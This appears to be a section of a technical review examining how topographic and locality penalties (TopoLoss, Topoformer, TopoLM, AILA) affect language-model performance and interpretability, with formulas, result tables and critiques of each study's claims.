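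Deb and colleagues trained GPT-Neo on Wikipedia and NanoGPT on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using models with about 125 million parameters. They tested them on BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers an acceptable sentence to a nearly identical unacceptable one. The topographic versions of GPT-Neo scored about as well as the ordinary one, and those of NanoGPT did nearly as well as theirs. In an image network, however, the strongest penalty tested reduced accuracy by 25 per cent.

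To see what the language maps represented, they swapped words at various distances and measured how much each neuron's response changed. The influence of a word $\Delta$ places away roughly follows

$$c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta} .$$

The second term fades much faster. With $a = b = 1$, a word nine places away has a weight of 0.1 in the first term and about 0.0001 in the second. Some clusters contained neurons dominated by the fast term, others contained neurons dominated by the slow term, and a third kind fitted neither description. Recordings from the human brain have also found groups of neurons with different time windows, but Deb and colleagues say more work is needed to establish a more precise correspondence.

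The penalty doesn't refer to time windows, so these clusters are a real finding about the trained models. They are not very surprising, though, because neighbours with similar incoming weights respond similarly to almost everything, which makes a map of nearly any property look smooth.

When Deb and colleagues pruned the models by setting the smallest weights to zero, the topographic models lost less performance than ordinary ones. The team also shrank the weight maps, which works because neighbouring neurons are partly interchangeable. Removing 80 per cent of the weights in the topographic layers cut GPT-Neo from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, and the most strongly topographic versions kept their performance.

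These are efficiency gains, and it's less clear that they help anyone understand the model. If neighbours duplicate one another, one description may be enough for a whole patch of neurons. But ablating a single neuron will then reveal little, because its neighbours can perform much of the same function. Deb and colleagues don't report ablating a whole patch in a language model to see what it contributes.

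### Local pools of queries

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) changes the attention calculation instead of adding a penalty. The model, first presented at a workshop in 2024, was an early attempt to give a language model this kind of spatial map.

Their first change, spatial querying, arranges the query and key channels on grids. Each key channel meets the sum of a small neighbourhood of query channels instead of a single one:

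$$q_t \cdot k_s \quad\text{becomes}\quad q_t^\top M\, k_s ,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones that defines the neighbourhoods. Suppose the query is (1, 2, 0) and the key is (3, 1, 2), which normally gives a score of 5. If the three key channels meet the sums of query channels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, the pooled query is (3, 2, 1) and the score is 13.

In this small example, the model could learn query weights that undo the pooling, so pooling encourages smooth maps but does not guarantee them. Pooling over larger neighbourhoods blurs the queries more and is probably harder to undo. Accuracy fell steadily as the neighbourhoods grew.

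The second change, spatial reweighting, affects the value and output matrices. Each output channel of $W_O$ can read only from value channels near it on the grid, and its weights start out large and positive. This is closer to a wiring cost because it rules out long connections. Neither change affects the MLPs or the embeddings. The model has only one attention head per layer, since separate heads would have no natural arrangement relative to one another.

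In a one-layer model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, spatial querying lowered accuracy from 83 to 81 per cent, and using both changes lowered it to 75. Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer model to fill in missing words. It scored 75.3 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model with one head and 78.1 for one with several. Giving up multiple heads therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost. The largest drop was in judging how similar two sentences are, where the model scored 75.1, compared with 82.1 for the ordinary one-head model.

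The maps were clearest for broad differences in meaning, such as whether a sentence was about something living or something concrete. *Brain-like functional organization in Topographic Transformer models of language processing* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024), a shorter paper on the same model, reports that a classifier using the units' activity could tell concrete sentences from abstract ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The classifier did no better than chance at telling whether a verb agreed with its subject.

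An ordinary model had similar decoding scores, so the Topoformer mainly rearranged information that the ordinary model also contained. The coloured maps can exaggerate how specialised the units are, because they show small differences between two otherwise very similar patterns of activity. There is no separate hot spot for living things. Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic units remain a problem and that the main directions in their maps were not easy to interpret.

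The comparison with the brain has a similar limit. In scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, the two strongest patterns shared by brain and model also matched on new sentences, but the match did not depend on topography. The Topoformer added the ability to draw the shared pattern as a map.

### Neighbours with correlated activity

*TopoLM* keeps ordinary multi-head attention and trains nearby units to be active together. Its 784 residual channels fill a 28 by 28 grid, and the penalty applies to the outputs of every attention layer and MLP before they join the residual stream. For pairs of units in small neighbourhoods of layer $k$, training compares a list of correlations between their activations, $r_k$, with a list of inverse distances, $d_k$:

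$$\mathrm{SL}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_k, d_k)\right), \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{SL}_k .$$

The penalty is 0 if correlation rises exactly in line with closeness, and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. The study describes this as an easily computed stand-in for wiring length, but the formula contains no weights, so it does not directly favour sparse or short connections.

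Each layer has its own random assignment of channels to grid positions. When the researchers left this out, the model lowered its penalty by passing the same pattern from layer to layer through the residual stream. Separate layouts also avoid the shared channel order that a wiring cost requires, which is necessarily a compromise. But a patch in one layer has no counterpart at the same place in the next, so the maps don't help a person trace a computation through the model.

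The researchers trained TopoLM and an ordinary version on 10 billion tokens of web text:

| Measure | Ordinary model | TopoLM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| BLiMP | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GLUE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Brain-Score (prediction of brain activity) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

They conclude that the maps come at "virtually no cost", which is fair for GLUE and Brain-Score. But the higher validation loss means about 12 per cent higher perplexity, and the five-point drop on BLiMP is noticeable. Brain-Score also fell slightly, so topography didn't make the model's activity a better predictor of brain activity.

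TopoLM's layout resembles the brain's in some respects. Units that prefer verbs and units that prefer nouns form separate patches, as they do in brain scans. The researchers measured this with Moran's $I$, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. The value was 0.48 for TopoLM, 0.11 for the ordinary model and 0.96 for the brain. The patches were much clearer for concrete words (0.80) than for abstract ones (0.23), which also fits an earlier brain study.

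The scores depend on how the models' activity is processed. A brain scanner averages over many neurons, so the researchers blurred the activity to imitate this. Blurring raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, but it also raised the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, although that model has no meaningful layout. The unblurred scores are therefore the better evidence. The researchers didn't switch off the verb or noun patches, so it is unknown whether TopoLM relies on them to process verbs and nouns.

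### Switching groups of units on and off

Two studies from 2026 tested what topographic units do by intervening on them. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, images and sound. They placed all its layers on one continuous sheet and used a spatial penalty like TopoLM's. A trained matrix connects each layer to the sheet, so one unit on the sheet can combine several of the model's channels, whereas swaps can only reorder them.

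Suppressing the 10 per cent of image units most selective for faces left the model hardly able to identify faces, but it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Driving 15 per cent of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every input. Driving the units for other categories had much weaker effects. On a benchmark that combines images, sound and text, the model scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 43.7 for a version fine-tuned without the spatial penalty.

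This is good causal evidence that the face units matter for recognising faces. It's weaker evidence for topography, because the researchers selected the units by their responses rather than their positions. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations work in models without a spatial layout. The map makes the units easier to target as a group, but the same group might be scattered across an ordinary model.

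Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, compared models trained with and without a topographic penalty. They trained vision transformers on 100 classes of image and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units in each attention output matrix:

$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 ,$$

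where the sum runs over adjacent pairs. They call this TopoLoss too, but it isn't the same as Deb and colleagues' formula. Shrinking every weight lowers this penalty, whereas the cosine version ignores the overall scale.

For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units most active on images of that class and copied their activations into the model's run on an image of another class. They then divided the resulting change in the output scores by the change from copying the activations of 16 random units.

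| Penalty strength | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

Randomly chosen units would be 10.62 grid steps apart on average, and even under the strongest penalty the 16 units were only about 6 per cent closer together. At a strength of 0.1, the effect of copying them had already grown by a third, but the distance between them had not changed significantly. The penalty seems to have concentrated influence in fewer units, and spatial clustering can't explain most of this. The average selectivity for particular classes was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest one, so individual units became no more selective.

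### Keeping attention within blocks of tokens

AILA, short for Artificial Intelligence Localist Architecture, concerns token locality. Diederich (2025), in *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, divides a text into blocks of tokens and tries to keep attention inside them. The training loss includes a group penalty on the query and key matrices:

$$\sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^{(h)} \left( \lVert W_{Q,i}^{(h)} \rVert_F + \lVert W_{K,i}^{(h)} \rVert_F \right) ,$$

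where $h$ runs over attention heads, $i$ runs over blocks, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because of the square root, the penalty tends to push all the weights of a group to zero together. A single locality setting, $\lambda$, scales every $\alpha_i^{(h)}$, from 0 for an ordinary model to 1 for the most local one.

It's hard to see how this formula would produce local attention. It assigns each block of token positions its own rows of the query matrix, but in a transformer every token uses the same matrix, and its rows (or columns, depending on notation) correspond to residual channels. Even if the penalty did set a token's query to zero, the token's attention scores would all be equal, so its attention would spread evenly over the whole text.

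Diederich tested the method on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 2.1 million training tokens. The models had two layers, three heads per layer and about 23 million parameters, and each block was five consecutive tokens. Diederich measured interpretability mainly by attention entropy, $-\sum_s A_{ts}\log_2 A_{ts}$. A head that attends equally to $2^H$ tokens has an entropy of $H$ bits.

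| Locality setting | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of tokens | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0 | 7.18 | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Diederich recommends a locality setting of 0.6 as the best balance between interpretability and performance. At that setting, attention is barely more local than in the ordinary model, covering the equivalent of 141 tokens instead of 145. Only the highest setting narrows attention much, and its perplexity is almost twice as high. This comparison is uncertain because training could stop once validation perplexity fell below 10, so the models may have stopped at different stages of learning. Diederich also describes the locality setting as something users could change without retraining, but the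 performance results come from separately trained models.

The scores are suspiciously good, since even the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has a perplexity of about 18 on a standard version of this text. One possible explanation is that the models could attend to later tokens, including the word they had to predict. If a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, average attention entropy over a 200-token passage can't exceed about 6.2 bits, yet most of the reported values are above 7.

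A follow-up, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025), uses a more sensible penalty. It multiplies each attention share by the distance between the two tokens' blocks and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{t,s} A_{ts}\; d\big(\text{block}(t), \text{block}(s)\big) .$$

This resembles a wiring cost with attention shares in place of weights and distances in the text in place of distances between units. The blocks contain two to ten tokens and end where the similarity between neighbouring tokens' embeddings drops. Diederich fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on a single book, with five random seeds per setting:

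| Penalty across the 12 layers | Perplexity | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 2.42 |
| Equal in every layer | 9.27 | 2.31 |
| Rising steeply towards the last layer | 7.87 | 2.43 |

With fixed five-token blocks, perplexity was about 49.5, so placing the boundaries sensibly helped a great deal. But the steep version, which Diederich favours, has slightly higher entropy than the model without a penalty. The penalty's strength in layer $l$, counting from 0, is $(l/11)^5$, or about 0.02 in the sixth layer. Performance probably drops only a little because the penalty is so weak in most of the model.

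Low attention entropy would not be good evidence that people understand a head. In OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit, one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens, so its entropy is as high as possible, yet researchers can explain what it does. A head that attends to a single token has low entropy but can be hard to understand if nobody knows what information it copies. Diederich calls entropy a proxy and recommends testing whether experts can follow the model's reasoning. Draye and colleagues have stronger support for their sparse attention, which doesn't favour nearby tokens, because they used patching to measure which links affected the answer.

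Attention patterns can easily mislead, as one of Diederich's examples shows. The sentence begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity" and ends with a safety alert. In the last layer of the follow-up's preferred model, the final full stop gives 58 per cent of its attention to "The neural network". Diederich takes this to mean that the model bases its safety decision mainly on the sentence's subject. But GPT-2's heads often attend heavily to a text's first token when they have nothing useful to copy, and here that token is part of the phrase. Blocking this attention and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish the two explanations.
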